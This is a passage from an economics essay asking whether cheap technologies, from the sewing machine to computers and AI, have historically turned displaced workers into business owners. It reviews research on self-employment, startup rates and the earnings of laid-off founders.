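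In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a policy brief on the same research, Feigenbaum and Gross point out that people in the 1920s and 1930s wrongly feared these openings for the young had gone for good. This is encouraging for today's graduates, but AI seems to be affecting the young first. The operators' younger sisters could also turn to clerical work, but office tasks are what language models are good at.

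AT&T owned the telephone switchboards before automation and the mechanical switches afterward. A dismissed operator could not sensibly have opened a rival exchange, because a telephone is useful only if it connects to everyone else's. She might have bought AT&T shares if she had savings. The next cohort succeeded entirely by finding other employers.

### Machines that suited small owners

The optimists can point to better examples than these, such as the sewing machine, which one person could run with a foot pedal. It was expensive for a working family, but from the 1850s Singer sold it on installments, so a seamstress could start earning with the machine before she had finished paying for it. Plenty of dressmakers and tailors worked for themselves this way. Many other women sewed at home for a contractor who paid by the piece. Like the hand-loom weavers, they owned their machines but had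 very little say over what they earned.

The motor truck is probably the strongest case. One driver with one truck can sell a complete service, such as moving a load of furniture across town. In 1917 Ford offered the chassis of its one-ton truck for $600. Carter explains that large railroad companies, by contrast, were more profitable than small ones, and the industry became highly concentrated. A railroad had to own its track, while a trucker could drive on roads that taxpayers had built.

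In principle, small electric motors should have helped small workshops compete with large factories by removing one of the main advantages of size. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts, which favored big buildings. A motor could drive a single lathe, and the workshop's owner could buy electricity from a power company instead of running an engine.

But the artisan shop did not come back. Before factories widely adopted electric power in the 1920s, the heaviest machines had to stand near the power source, and laborers spent their days moving half-finished goods around the plant. Electricity let factories arrange their machines in the order of the work, which saved labor, space and working capital. Katz and Margo associate the shift to electricity with much higher output. A one-room workshop could buy the same motor, but it had no long production line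 to rearrange.

In the 1850s, silk ribbon weavers in Coventry worked power looms in their own cottages. A central steam engine drove all the looms, rather like a shared electricity supply, so no weaver had to buy a whole engine. That need had kept cotton weavers from using power looms at home. Allen notes that weaving in the Coventry cottages still cost more than weaving in a factory.

So a low price isn't enough to make workers into owners. Power looms and trucks were both affordable, but one truck could support its owner, while a loom owner needed 99 more looms and a steam engine. It also helps if somebody else provides the expensive part, as governments did with roads and power companies did with generators. An AI subscription has this advantage, because the customer doesn't have to buy a data center. Electric motors had it too, but large firms gained more from them than small firms did.

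Anyone can buy a cheap machine, not just the workers it displaces. When trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, a wagon driver's knowledge of the streets and customers was useful in the new trade. His employer had the same knowledge, and also had horses and a stable to sell. A shopkeeper's son with $600 could buy a truck without any experience of the trade or any property to sell.

More recent data suggest that startup costs and scale still affect where small owners can survive. In *The Transformation of Self Employment*, Colaiacovo, Dalton and colleagues found that the share of US self-employment in industries with high startup costs fell from 53% in 1970 to 23% about half a century later. In their 2016 data, high capital requirements were associated with lower profits for small businesses. Self-employment has largely moved to industries that are cheap to enter, and the self-employed have become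 less likely to be among the top earners. This is what one would expect if cheap entry attracts more competitors.

### Did ownership broaden?

If ownership means working for oneself, it became much less common. No single definition covers the whole period, but the decline is clear. Ruggles reports that in 1850 about two-thirds of American men were self-employed farmers or proprietors, unpaid sons in a family business, or slaves, so not all of them were independent owners. More than a third of workers were self-employed in 1910 (Stone, *Being Their Own Boss*, 2020). The share was 18.5% in 1948 and 7.5% in 2003 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Self-employment rates, 1948-2003*, 2004).

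Stone's figure of 9% for 2020 may reflect a different way of counting rather than a recovery. The government's usual figures count people who own an incorporated business as employees of their own company. These owners made up about 3% of total employment in 1989–93 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010), so including or excluding them can easily produce a difference of that size.

Self-employment also fell in other rich countries. *The Relationship between Entrepreneurship and Economic Development* (Wennekers, van Stel and colleagues, 2010) describes a decline lasting centuries, interrupted in many advanced economies only in the 1970s and 1980s. In the United States, self-employment outside farming began to rise in the early 1970s, before most offices had a personal computer. Blau attributes the rise partly to changes in technology, but also to changes in the mix of industries, tax rates and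 Social Security retirement benefits.

The most obvious reason US self-employment fell after World War II is that agriculture shrank, and farming has always had an unusually high share of self-employed people (still 41.8% in 2003). Factories and large firms then drew in workers who might otherwise have owned a shop.

Many people gave up a business, or the prospect of inheriting one, because a job paid better, so a fall in self-employment doesn't mean that people became poorer. American men's median age at first marriage fell by 3.6 years between 1890 and 1960, and Ruggles connects this to well-paid jobs that young men could get without waiting to inherit their fathers' land. In the occupational choice model, people move from self-employment to jobs when wages rise faster than the income from a small business.

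Mechanization created new owners, but there is little evidence that many of them were people it had displaced. Mill owners needed thousands of pounds in capital, and the farmers who expanded were those who had stayed in farming. The main exceptions were farmers who left and did well by selling land they had owned before tractors arrived. Dressmakers and truckers show that a machine can support a small business, but not that the owners had lost jobs to the machines they used.

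Most people whose families had worked in the old trades eventually did better as employees in new jobs, often a generation later. Optimists now expect new businesses to provide those gains. If AI leaves plenty of well-paid jobs, employment could provide them again, though existing workers would bear much of the losses, as the telephone operators did. If it doesn't, as in Autor and Thompson's bleaker future, displaced workers would need income from ownership to replace their wages. Ownership didn't replace the lost earnings of the weavers, tenant farmers or operators.

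## Did computers, the internet and cloud services spread business ownership?

Computers looked much better suited to small owners than power looms or factory motors, because one person could afford a computer and do useful work with it. Others had paid for the expensive infrastructure, such as the internet's cables and later the data centers that cloud companies rent out by the hour. Software took over bookkeeping and typesetting that small businesses used to pay for, and a website let them reach customers anywhere. If cheap tools turn workers into owners, more workers should have become owners in the decades after 1980.

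In the United States the opposite happened. As computing got cheaper, the rate at which people started firms went down.

### The falling startup rate

The US startup rate, which is the share of firms with at least one employee that are new, averaged 12.0% in the late 1980s and 10.6% just before the Great Recession of 2007–2009. It fell below 8% during the recession. *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014) calculated these rates from Census Bureau records that cover every such firm outside farming.

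Figures from the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, go back further and show that new firms fell from 16.5% of all firms in 1977 to 10.8% in 2006. The number of new firms hardly changed, going from 564,000 to 557,000, while the total number of firms grew by about half, from roughly 3.4 million to 5.2 million. The share fell because the number of new firms didn't grow with the economy.

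The startup rate leaves out people who work alone, but freelancing did not make up for its decline. In *What's driving the decline in entrepreneurship?*, Kozeniauskas (2025) used a large government survey of households and found that the share of the labor force self-employed outside farming also fell.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms aged five or less, share of all firms | 47% (late 1980s) | 39% (before the Great Recession) | Decker and colleagues |
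| Their share of employment | 18.9% (late 1980s) | 13.4% (before the Great Recession) | Decker and colleagues |
| Self-employed, share of labor force | 11.4% (1987) | 9.6% (2015) | Kozeniauskas |
| Self-employed with 10 or more employees, share of labor force | 1.56% (1991) | 1.19% (2015) | Kozeniauskas |

The survey classifies people by their main job, so someone who works in an office and sells furniture online in the evenings counts as an employee. The internet may therefore have spread side businesses that these figures exclude, though a side business is not much of a replacement for a lost salary.

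Decker and colleagues found that the startup rate fell in every major sector and all 50 states, so one industry or one state's laws are unlikely to explain the decline. New firms did not get bigger to compensate. The economy was also shifting from manufacturing to retail and services, where firms open and close more often, so the startup rate might have been expected to rise.

High-tech industries were a partial exception, because their startup rate began to fall only after 2000. Computers therefore seem to have kept creating opportunities for new hardware and software firms for about two decades. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) reported that growth also slowed after 2000 at the country's fastest-growing firms, including those in Silicon Valley.

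The startup rate had stopped falling by the 2010s but stayed near 8% for years after the recession. Since 2020, Americans have filed far more applications for the tax number that a new business needs, although many applicants never open a firm with employees.

### Why cheaper computers might mean fewer founders

In Kozeniauskas's data, the estimated cost of using a given amount of computing equipment and software for a year fell by 58% between 1987 and 2015, but this did not create more founders. Under the occupational choice model it should have, because a cheaper input makes businesses more profitable.

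Computers may have made employment more attractive than business ownership for some skilled workers. Salgado (2020), in *Technical Change and Entrepreneurship*, argues that computers and other equipment make skilled workers more productive but replace less skilled ones. When equipment gets cheaper, employers bid up skilled workers' wages. A skilled person's potential business also becomes more profitable, but her salary can rise by more.

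Suppose an engineer runs her own firm because it earns her $95,000 and a job would pay $90,000. Cheaper computers raise the firm's profit to $105,000 and her potential salary to $115,000, so she closes the firm and takes a job. Also suppose a records clerk earns $40,000 in his job and could earn $37,000 from a business. Computers cut his pay to $35,000 and raise the potential business income to $38,000, so he becomes an owner but earns $2,000 less than he did before.

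Salgado tested this idea with a survey that has followed about 5,000 American families since 1968. He counted household heads as entrepreneurs if they were self-employed, worked in a business they owned, and had a managerial or professional occupation. Their share of households fell from 7.8% in 1985 to 3.9% in 2014. Among college graduates the share fell from 12.2% to 5.3%, and among people with a high school education or less it fell from 4.7% to 2.7%. If the graduates' rate had not changed, the overall share would have fallen by about one percentage point instead of four.

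People also moved into business less often. Of households with no business or self-employment in 1985, 8.1% had moved into one or the other two years later, compared with 4.2% at the end of the period. Graduates who became entrepreneurs increasingly came from well-paid jobs. Their past earnings rose by 35% over the three decades, against 10% for graduates who stayed in their jobs. This trend is not encouraging for someone who has just lost an ordinary office job.

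When Salgado put the actual changes in equipment prices, graduate numbers and the wage gap into his model, the model produced a fall of 3.8 percentage points, almost exactly the real one. Technology that favored skilled workers accounted for half of the fall, while cheaper equipment and the growing number of graduates each accounted for about a quarter. He concludes that much of the decline came from technological progress and shouldn't cause concern, since people gave up businesses for better jobs.

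That explanation works well for the engineer but less well for the clerk. Cheaper equipment should have pushed more people like him into business, but the share of entrepreneurs among less educated people fell by over 40%, so something else must have been discouraging them.

### Did starting a business get more expensive?

Kozeniauskas agrees that the wages of skilled workers explain much of *who* stopped founding businesses. Between the early 1990s and the early 2010s, the share of people running a business with at least ten employees fell by 48% among those with more than a bachelor's degree, but only 5% among those who hadn't finished high school. The pattern holds without finance and professional services, so it isn't just the result of doctors and lawyers joining larger practices.

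But he finds that higher wages for skilled workers do not explain the overall decline. Cheap computing raises profits for every founder, and in his model this roughly cancels the effect of those wages on the total number of entrepreneurs. Once he includes other changes in the economy, technology that favors skilled workers slightly increases that number.

Jiang and Sohail (2023), in *Skill-Biased Entrepreneurial Decline*, reach a similar result with a different method. In their model, about 70% of the overall decline in entrepreneurship comes from technology that raised productivity regardless of skill, combined with the rising share of graduates. The growing pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers contributes little to the decline by itself. It mostly determines who leaves entrepreneurship, and it raises the share of less skilled people among the entrepreneurs who remain.

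Kozeniauskas attributes the overall decline to three other changes, which turn out to be of fairly similar importance:

- The one-time cost of entering business rose 3.6-fold between 1987 and 2015.
- The fixed cost of running a business each year rose 2.4-fold.
- Large firms without an owner-manager became more productive.

In 1987 the cost of entry was about 25% of a typical entrepreneur's annual operating profit. For a business with $100,000 in annual operating profit, that is $25,000, and a 3.6-fold rise would bring the cost to $90,000.

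If this is right, it contradicts the first premise of the optimistic argument, that new technology makes it cheaper to start a business. Entry costs could have more than tripled while computers, websites and advertising tools became much cheaper because Kozeniauskas's estimate covers more than founders' spending. He calculated how high entry costs would have to be for the model to match the observed fall in new firms, so they include anything that deters founders and isn't elsewhere in the model. That could be licensing rules, the difficulty of finding a new idea, or the money needed to win customers from established brands. Comparing industries, he found suggestive evidence that both regulation and computer-heavy technology played a role.

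Computer-heavy technology could raise the cost of starting a business by raising customers' expectations, even though each computer is cheap. A shopkeeper in 1980 needed a till and some stock. By 2015 her own tools cost less, but to compete with a big online retailer on delivery, she would have needed warehouses and software to track every parcel.

Slower labor force growth is another possible cause, since a country with fewer new workers and customers needs fewer new firms. Kozeniauskas finds that accounting for it leaves less of the decline to explain but doesn't change the relative importance of the other causes.

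These models disagree about the total, and I wouldn't put much weight on any one percentage.

 

All three do agree that the people best placed to start businesses increasingly chose jobs instead, because the jobs paid well.

### Dominant firms

Computers may also have helped big companies more than small ones. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examined US census records of firms in six large sectors from 1982 to 2012. In all six, the biggest firms in each industry took a growing share of sales. In the average retail industry, the top four firms' share rose by 2.3 percentage points every five years. The share of US employment at firms with more than 5,000 employees also rose, from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016.

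The internet makes it easier to compare prices, so customers can switch to the cheapest or best seller. A small shop can now sell to the whole country, but the best national seller can also compete for its local customers. Software also gives large firms an advantage, because it costs a lot to develop and very little to use in one more store. Walmart, for example, built stock and supplier tracking systems that smaller competitors could hardly have afforded.

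Weak enforcement of competition law may also be part of the explanation, but Autor and colleagues doubt that it is the main one. Europe shows similar trends despite stricter authorities, and the industries that became more concentrated also tended to become more productive.

The rise of these firms affects how income divides between workers and owners. In the paper's model, the share of a firm's output that goes to its workers is

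labor share = α ÷ markup,

where α measures how much production depends on labor, and the markup is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.6, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 pays out 50% to workers, and a dominant firm with a markup of 1.5 pays out 40%. Suppose the dominant firm grows from 20% of its industry to 50%. The industry's labor share then falls from 48% to 45%, even though neither firm has changed what it pays.

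The data fit this account fairly well. Most of the fall in the labor share came from sales moving to firms with lower labor shares, rather than from the average firm paying workers a smaller share. In manufacturing, a 10-point rise in the top four firms' share of sales went with a fall of about 1.5 points in the labor share. This correlation doesn't prove that concentration caused the fall.

In retail, small owners lost market share to chains. Decker and colleagues cite research showing that single-shop businesses' share of US retail activity fell from 70% in 1948 to 60% in 1967 and 39% in 1997. Chains were gaining before shops had computers, but single-shop businesses lost share faster afterward. A sales assistant who lost her job in 1997 would have found it harder to open her own shop than her mother would have, and the profits she might have earned were going to the chains' shareholders.

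### Cloud computing and ride-hailing

Cloud computing made some business ideas cheaper to test. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, a new internet company no longer had to buy its own servers. This saving did not apply to businesses such as restaurants and hairdressers, which had never needed servers. The national startup rate did not return to its earlier level in the years after the recession.

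The evidence is clearer that ride-hailing apps such as Uber led more people to start businesses, by giving founders a fallback source of income. Suppose a business has an even chance of making $80,000 or nothing, for an average of $40,000. Someone with a $45,000 job would probably keep it. If she could earn $25,000 by driving after the business failed, the average would rise to $52,500, and her worst outcome would be $25,000 instead of nothing.

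*Launching with a Parachute* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) compared cities that ride-hailing apps reached at different times. It found that the apps' arrival raised new business registrations in a city by about 5%. Lending to newly registered small businesses rose by a similar proportion, and internet searches about entrepreneurship rose by about 7%.

The 5% probably wasn't just drivers registering themselves as businesses. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, ride-hailing didn't much change what kinds of businesses people started or where in a city they opened them.

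The effect was larger in places with lower incomes, tighter credit and more uncertainty about wages. This supports the ownership argument, because displaced workers often have little money and poor access to loans. But the study counts registrations rather than following people, so it can't show whether the founders had lost jobs. Registering a business also doesn't mean it will earn enough to support its owner.

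Uber also cut some taxi drivers' pay. McLemore (2025), in *Entrepreneurship in times of changing technology and labor markets*, compared cities before and after Uber arrived, using census survey data from 2009 to 2022. Hourly earnings fell by 8.5–9.8% for taxi drivers who worked for an employer. The app made it safer for other people to start a business, but nothing suggests that these drivers were starting businesses themselves.

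The 5% increase is consistent with the long national decline, because a comparison between cities leaves out changes that affected all of them. If other causes cut entry by 20% in every city and ride-hailing raised it by 5%, a city with the apps would still see a 16% fall (0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84). The startup rate fell by more than a third between the late 1980s and the years after the Great Recession, so a 5% increase could offset only a small part of the decline.

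### Replacing workers or changing their work

Whether a technology replaces workers may affect what kind of founders it creates. *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship* (Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner, 2024), a research review, distinguishes AI that automates jobs from AI that changes jobs without necessarily displacing anyone. The evidence it reviews suggests that AI that automates jobs leads to more necessity entrepreneurship in a region, while AI that changes jobs leads to more opportunity entrepreneurship.

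If software that settles claims by itself replaces an insurance clerk's work, she might go freelance because nobody is hiring claims clerks. Software that helps her spot fraud makes her more valuable, and she might leave a good job to sell fraud checks to several insurers. The same program can do both, by replacing junior clerks while making senior ones more valuable.

The evidence is still thin. In their review, Fossen and colleagues note that most papers on AI and entrepreneurship are conceptual, and that researchers define AI so differently that results can be hard to interpret. A regional pattern also doesn't show who the founders are. The review includes an analysis of German survey data, in which entrepreneurs, especially those with staff, used AI considerably more often than employees did. That could mean AI helps people become owners, or just that owners are free to choose their tools.

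Fossen and colleagues associate technology that improves people's work with more opportunity entrepreneurship. This is in some tension with Salgado's account, in which computers improved graduates' work but fewer of them founded businesses. Both can be true, because a more productive worker can earn more either as an employee or as a business owner. Whether she starts a business depends on which income rises faster, and for American graduates between 1985 and 2014 it was apparently the salary.

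If AI lowers the pay for skilled office work, as computers did for records clerks, more graduates might start businesses and the startup rate might recover.

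## How many people start a business after losing a job, and how do they fare?

Losing a job makes people more likely to start a business, but only a small minority ever do, according to surveys and tax records that follow individuals. Findings differ on how well those businesses perform, partly because the studies cover very different people and compare them with different groups.

### The United States in January 2026

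Every two years the US government asks a large sample of households whether anyone lost a job in the previous three years, and what that person does now. In January 2026, 1.94 million people who had lost a full-time job they had held for at least three years were working again. About 8% of them, or 152,000, were self-employed or worked unpaid in a family business, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*.

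The 8% covers only people who had found work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that among all workers displaced from jobs they had held for three years or more, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labor force. If people who lost full-time jobs found work at the same rate, about 5% of them were working for themselves (0.66 × 0.08 ≈ 0.05).

The share varied a lot between industries.

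| Industry of lost job | Working again | Self-employed or unpaid family workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and health services | 232,000 | 36,000 | 16% |
| Professional and business services | 281,000 | 38,000 | 14% |
| Financial activities | 173,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 440,000 | 14,000 | 3% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 235,000 | 6,000 | 3% |
| All industries | 1,942,000 | 152,000 | 8% |

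A laid-off consultant can sell much the same work from home, while a machinist would need a workshop. Since language models mostly do office work, the people they displace may start businesses more often than factory workers did. But these industry figures come from very few people. Each respondent represents a few thousand Americans, so the figure of 14,000 former factory workers may come from only about five respondents. The gap between consultants and factory workers is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

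The 152,000 figure also excludes anyone who started a business in 2024 and had closed it by January 2026. If the survey counts owners of incorporated businesses as employees, as the usual US figures do, the figure leaves out displaced workers who incorporated their businesses too.

Of the displaced workers who were back in full-time employment, about 49% earned at least as much as in their old jobs, down from about 62% in the January 2024 survey. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20% or more. In the occupational choice model, worse job offers should push more people into business. The pay figures cover only employees, so they don't show whether the 152,000 did better or worse than the people who took jobs.

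### How much does a layoff raise the odds?

Some of the 152,000 would have gone into business anyway. To find out how many did so because they lost a job, researchers compare displaced workers with similar people who kept theirs. Ordinary dismissals are a poor test because employers choose whom to dismiss, and those workers may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect whether they start a business. Plant closures avoid much of this problem because everyone loses their job.

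Von Greiff (2009), in *Displacement and self-employment entry*, compared everyone in Sweden who lost a job in a plant closure in 1987 or 1988 with similar people from a random sample of 200,000 employees. Losing a job almost doubled the probability of entering self-employment in the following year. The effect was larger for people with weaker job prospects, as we would expect if bad job offers push people into business.

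The effect looks even larger in Norway. Røed and Skogstrøm (2010), in *Creative Unemployment*, compared people at companies that would go bankrupt within four years with people at stable ones. Working at a company headed for bankruptcy raised the share of men who became entrepreneurs by 3.7 percentage points, or 155%, and the share of women by 1.8 points, or 180%.

Those percentages are large because very few people start a business in normal times. If 3.7 points is a 155% increase, the normal rate for men must have been about 2.4% (3.7 / 1.55). So about 24 of every 1,000 men at stable companies became entrepreneurs, compared with about 61 of every 1,000 at companies heading for bankruptcy. Women had the larger percentage increase but only 18 extra founders per 1,000, because just 10 per 1,000 normally started businesses.

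The true effect of losing a job may be somewhat larger than this. Røed and Skogstrøm (2014) point out in *Job Loss and Entrepreneurship*, the published version of the study, that many people at stable companies lose their jobs too, which narrows the measured gap. But even if the effect were twice as large, about nine in ten of the men would not have become entrepreneurs.

In 2009, Brazil made it much cheaper to start a very small business by creating a new legal category for businesses with at most one employee. Owners register online, often with a single form, whereas registering an ordinary business typically took 83 days in 2013. They pay a fixed tax of roughly 50 reais a month, don't need an accountant, and get sickness and retirement benefits.

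*Job Loss and the Distributional Effects of Self-Employment Spells* (Dal-Ri, 2024) studied workplaces that lost at least 30% of their staff in a year, before and after this reform. Before the reform, a layoff raised the probability of registering as self-employed that year by 0.31 percentage points. After the reform, it raised the probability by 0.67 points that year and by another 0.91 points the following year. For workers in the bottom quarter of earners, a layoff had no measurable effect before the reform and raised the probability by 0.57 points after it. For the top quarter, the effect grew from 0.79 points to 1.54.

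This seems to support the premise that cheaper entry lets more displaced workers, including poorer ones, become owners, but the difference could also reflect more registration. The records cover only registered businesses, and many Brazilians work for themselves without registering. Dal-Ri cites research that found the reform led self-employed people to register without increasing their total number. A laid-off worker who would have cut hair for cash in 2008 might have registered to do the same work in 2012. Dal-Ri doesn't claim that the reform caused the difference. Even after the reform, layoffs led to only about 1.6 extra registered businesses per 100 workers over the two years (0.67 + 0.91 = 1.58).

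### The Canadian tax records

None of these entry figures show whether the businesses made money. *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on that. It uses the tax records of all Canadian taxpayers from 2001 to 2021, which link people to their employers and to any business they own. The records include freelancers and other tiny businesses, which most business data miss.

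D'Astous and colleagues followed workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years when their employer laid off at least 30% of its workforce in a single year between 2007 and 2015. Canadian employers must report whether each departing worker quit or lost the job, because this determines who can claim unemployment benefits. In Canadian research that the paper cites, only a quarter of the people who would have counted as part of a mass layoff without these reports had lost their jobs that way. In many of the other cases, the employer had merged or changed its name.

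The researchers paired each laid-off worker with someone of similar age, pay and time in the job who worked in the same industry and never went through a mass layoff. They compared how the two groups' lives changed from three years before the layoff to six years after it. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one Feigenbaum and Gross used for telephone operators. The two groups had followed similar paths before the layoffs, which makes it more plausible that losing the job caused the later differences.

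Laid-off workers' wages fell by an average of about C$15,000 a year at first and hadn't fully recovered six years later. This average includes people who found no job at all. Some workers took money out of their retirement savings.

D'Astous and colleagues found that the share of laid-off workers who owned an unincorporated business peaked at about 2.5 percentage points above the comparison group's. That is a big increase relative to the roughly 10% of people in the data who own a business, but it amounts to one extra owner for every 40 laid-off workers. The share who owned an incorporated business also rose, and the gap with the comparison group was still widening after six years, which suggests that at least some of these people stayed in business for a long time.

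The researchers compared each firm started by a laid-off worker with one started in the same year and industry by a similar person who had not been through a mass layoff (a "voluntary entrepreneur"). The table shows how much more or less the laid-off workers' firms had, as a yearly average over the five years after the founding year.

| Difference from voluntary entrepreneurs' firms | Incorporated | Unincorporated |
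|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −$63,625 | −$22,193 |
| Gross profit | −$29,979 | +$2,318 |
| Payroll | −$20,799 | −$992 |
| Number of employees | −1.08 | −0.09 |

Laid-off workers who set up incorporated firms earned about $30,000 a year less in gross profit than similar founders, while those with unincorporated firms earned about $2,300 more.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each kind of business needs. An incorporated firm tends to need money and management skill, and someone who has unexpectedly lost a job may not have had time to build either. The laid-off founders' incorporated firms started with about $137,000 less in assets than the comparison firms. Their first-year profits weren't measurably lower, but the gap appeared later. This is roughly what one would expect if a liquidity constraint had made them start too small, as in Evans and Jovanovic's model.

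An unincorporated business needs much less. Many people start one because they like being their own boss, and they may not mind earning little. A laid-off worker who has to pay the rent probably cares more about income, so she may choose better-paying customers or spend less on equipment.

The $2,300 advantage is less certain than it looks because it doesn't match the revenue and expense figures. The laid-off founders' unincorporated firms had $22,193 less revenue and $9,877 lower expenses, which should mean about $12,300 less profit. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers capped each variable separately at its 5th and 95th percentiles to stop a few huge firms from dominating the averages. With separate caps, average profit may no longer equal average revenue minus average expenses. The result may well describe typical small businesses correctly, but a different treatment of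 the extremes could give a different answer. The $30,000 gap for incorporated firms has a similar problem, though their sales, costs and profits all point to smaller businesses.

The researchers compared founders within each legal form, not one form with the other, so the results don't establish that displaced workers would do better not to incorporate, even though the paper's title and its advice to "aim low" suggest this. For example, if voluntary entrepreneurs made $100,000 in incorporated firms and $20,000 in unincorporated ones, laid-off founders would make about $70,000 and $22,300 respectively. Laid-off founders of incorporated firms would make less than their voluntary peers but still about three times as much as laid-off founders of unincorporated ones. The December 2025 draft doesn't give the real averages because its descriptive statistics were still awaiting a confidentiality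 review.

### Coworkers who owned businesses

D'Astous and colleagues also looked at what helped laid-off workers run incorporated firms. They split people into four equal groups by the share of coworkers at their old employer who owned a business of any kind. In the group with the lowest share, laid-off founders made about $94,000 a year less gross profit than voluntary entrepreneurs. In the group with the highest share, they made an estimated $12,000 more (−94,110 + 105,785 = 11,675), a difference too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

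Coworkers with businesses can explain how to register for taxes or find a first customer, and might become customers themselves. These workplaces may also have been in trades where running a firm is easier to learn. The researchers compared founders within broad industries and matched them on features of their old employers, such as size and age, which accounts for some of the difference between trades but probably not all of it.

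Surprisingly, a worker's position in the old employer's pay ranking made no measurable difference to how well the business did. Managing a department in a big company may be different from finding customers for a new one. If so, an insurer's middle managers would have less of an advantage over its clerks in running a business than their salaries suggest.

### Pushed founders who did well

Results are more encouraging in three studies of people pushed toward starting a business by a bad labor market or a troubled employer.

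In *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner (2020) studied about 640,000 LinkedIn profiles of American college graduates. They compared people of the same sex, college and major who graduated a year apart. A state unemployment rate 10 percentage points higher at graduation raised the share who started a firm by 2.1 points, from a normal rate of 2.2%. Unemployment rises by much less than 10 points in most recessions, so the usual effect would be smaller.

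The firms these graduates started in bad times grew as large as the ones started in good times, and were more likely to survive, attract venture capital or produce a patent. Hacamo and Kleiner used this result to test the talent and risk versions of the occupational choice model. In the talent version, a recession would mainly add weaker founders, because the most talented people start firms whatever the job market. In the risk version, it would add cautious people who are just as able. The evidence fits the risk version better. In a survey of over 1,100 people from the sample, founders who had graduated into weak job markets made more cautious choices between lotteries than other founders did.

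This is probably the most encouraging evidence for a 23-year-old who can't get a junior programming job. But the researchers deliberately included many graduates of highly selective universities such as Stanford and MIT, and about 15% of the firms received venture capital, nearly five times the normal rate. AI may also make a graduate's skills less useful, which a recession does not.

*Destructive Creation at Work* (Babina, 2019) looked at employees of US public companies in financial trouble. When an unexpected downturn hits an industry, companies with heavy debts have the most difficulty paying for new projects. Babina compared them with less indebted companies in the same downturn and found that a one standard deviation higher debt level led to 21% more departures to startups. Normally about 1.5% of employees leave to found or join a startup within three years, so the increase is about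 0.3 percentage points.

These departing employees were mostly well paid, and the firms they started employed more people, paid more and were more likely to survive than typical startups. The average startup in the data had an office and 11 employees in its first year. Babina argues that employees took good projects or clients that their employer could no longer afford to pursue. In line with this, the effect came from states where employers have trouble enforcing noncompete agreements, which bar departing employees from competing with them.

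Most of these people don't seem to have lost their jobs, since Babina found no significant rise in departures to unemployment. An account manager who sees her company struggling can line up clients before she resigns, but a claims clerk who learns that her department is closing has no clients to line up, because the policyholders are the insurer's customers.

The third case is a Swedish reform that made some jobs less secure. Swedish employers normally have to lay off the most recently hired workers first. From 2001, firms with ten or fewer employees could exempt two people from this rule, so workers with long service could now be laid off before newer colleagues. Entry into entrepreneurship among workers with less job security rose by 2.25 percentage points, or 33%, over five years compared with workers whose job security hadn't changed, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Risky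 Business* (2024). Their new firms did as well as other founders' firms or slightly better.

*From Employee to Entrepreneur*, an earlier presentation of the research by Hou, Jonsson and colleagues, suggests that the effect on entry may be smaller. The researchers found a rise of 3.2 points over three years when they compared firms with 2 to 15 employees, but 0.5 points when they compared only firms with 8 to 12, which are more alike. Founders who had faced the extra risk also had higher incomes than other founders, even ten years later.

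Qinglin Ouyang, one of the researchers, told Gustafsson in *Precarious employment increases chances of starting a business* that some employees decided it was the right time to pursue an idea they had already been considering. Unlike most people who have already lost their jobs, they could prepare while drawing a salary and could wait if the idea wasn't ready.

### Who was pushed, and compared with whom

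Differences between the founders explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the encouraging studies, founders had degrees, often from selective universities, or had valuable clients, or were still drawing a salary. The Canadian founders, by contrast, had been laid off. D'Astous and colleagues similarly say that the founders in the American studies probably started with more resources.

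Their finding about pay rank doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though Babina's successful founders were highly paid, because rank within a firm is different from pay. The best-paid person in a small café can earn less than a trainee at a bank, so someone with a high rank may not have savings or rich clients.

The studies also use different comparisons.

| Study | Who was pushed | Compared with | Result |
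|---|---|---|---|
| Hacamo and Kleiner | Graduates entering weak job markets | Graduates who founded firms after entering strong ones | As good or better |
| Babina | Well-paid staff of indebted companies | Typical startups | Better |
| Hou and colleagues | Employees whose jobs became less secure | Founders whose job security was unchanged | As good or better |
| D'Astous and colleagues | Laid-off workers | Similar founders who weren't laid off | Worse if incorporated, slightly better if not |
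| Patel | Displaced US workers | Displaced workers who took jobs | Larger earnings losses |

Patel (2024), *Out of the frying pan into the fire*, is the only one of these studies to compare displaced workers who became self-employed with those who took new jobs. Using the US displaced worker surveys from 1986 to 2020, Patel found that those who became self-employed lost more of their earnings. People with specialized skills were more likely to become self-employed after losing a job.

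This doesn't prove that going into business made them poorer. Someone who gets a good job offer will usually take it, so the self-employed probably include many people whose only alternative was a bad job or none. The choice of business may also matter, but it isn't clear how, because the paper's abstract says losses were larger for people who moved to a very different industry, while its plain-language summary says they were smaller.

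### The lost wage

Displaced workers who start businesses can easily do better than the average founder and still earn much less than they did before, because new businesses often earn little. Even those who find new jobs often fail to match their old wage. American workers who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010 earned nearly half of their old pay in the first few months and still earned 15% less than before after five years, according to research described in Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). Most of that loss came from the end of a productive match between worker and employer, which is hard to rebuild elsewhere.

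Suppose a clerk earned $60,000 before her layoff. After five years, similar clerks who found new work earn $51,000, or 15% less. She runs an unincorporated business that makes $40,000, which is $2,300 more than similar businesses make. By the Canadian study's measure, she is a success, but she earns $11,000 less than the clerks with jobs and $20,000 less than before her layoff.

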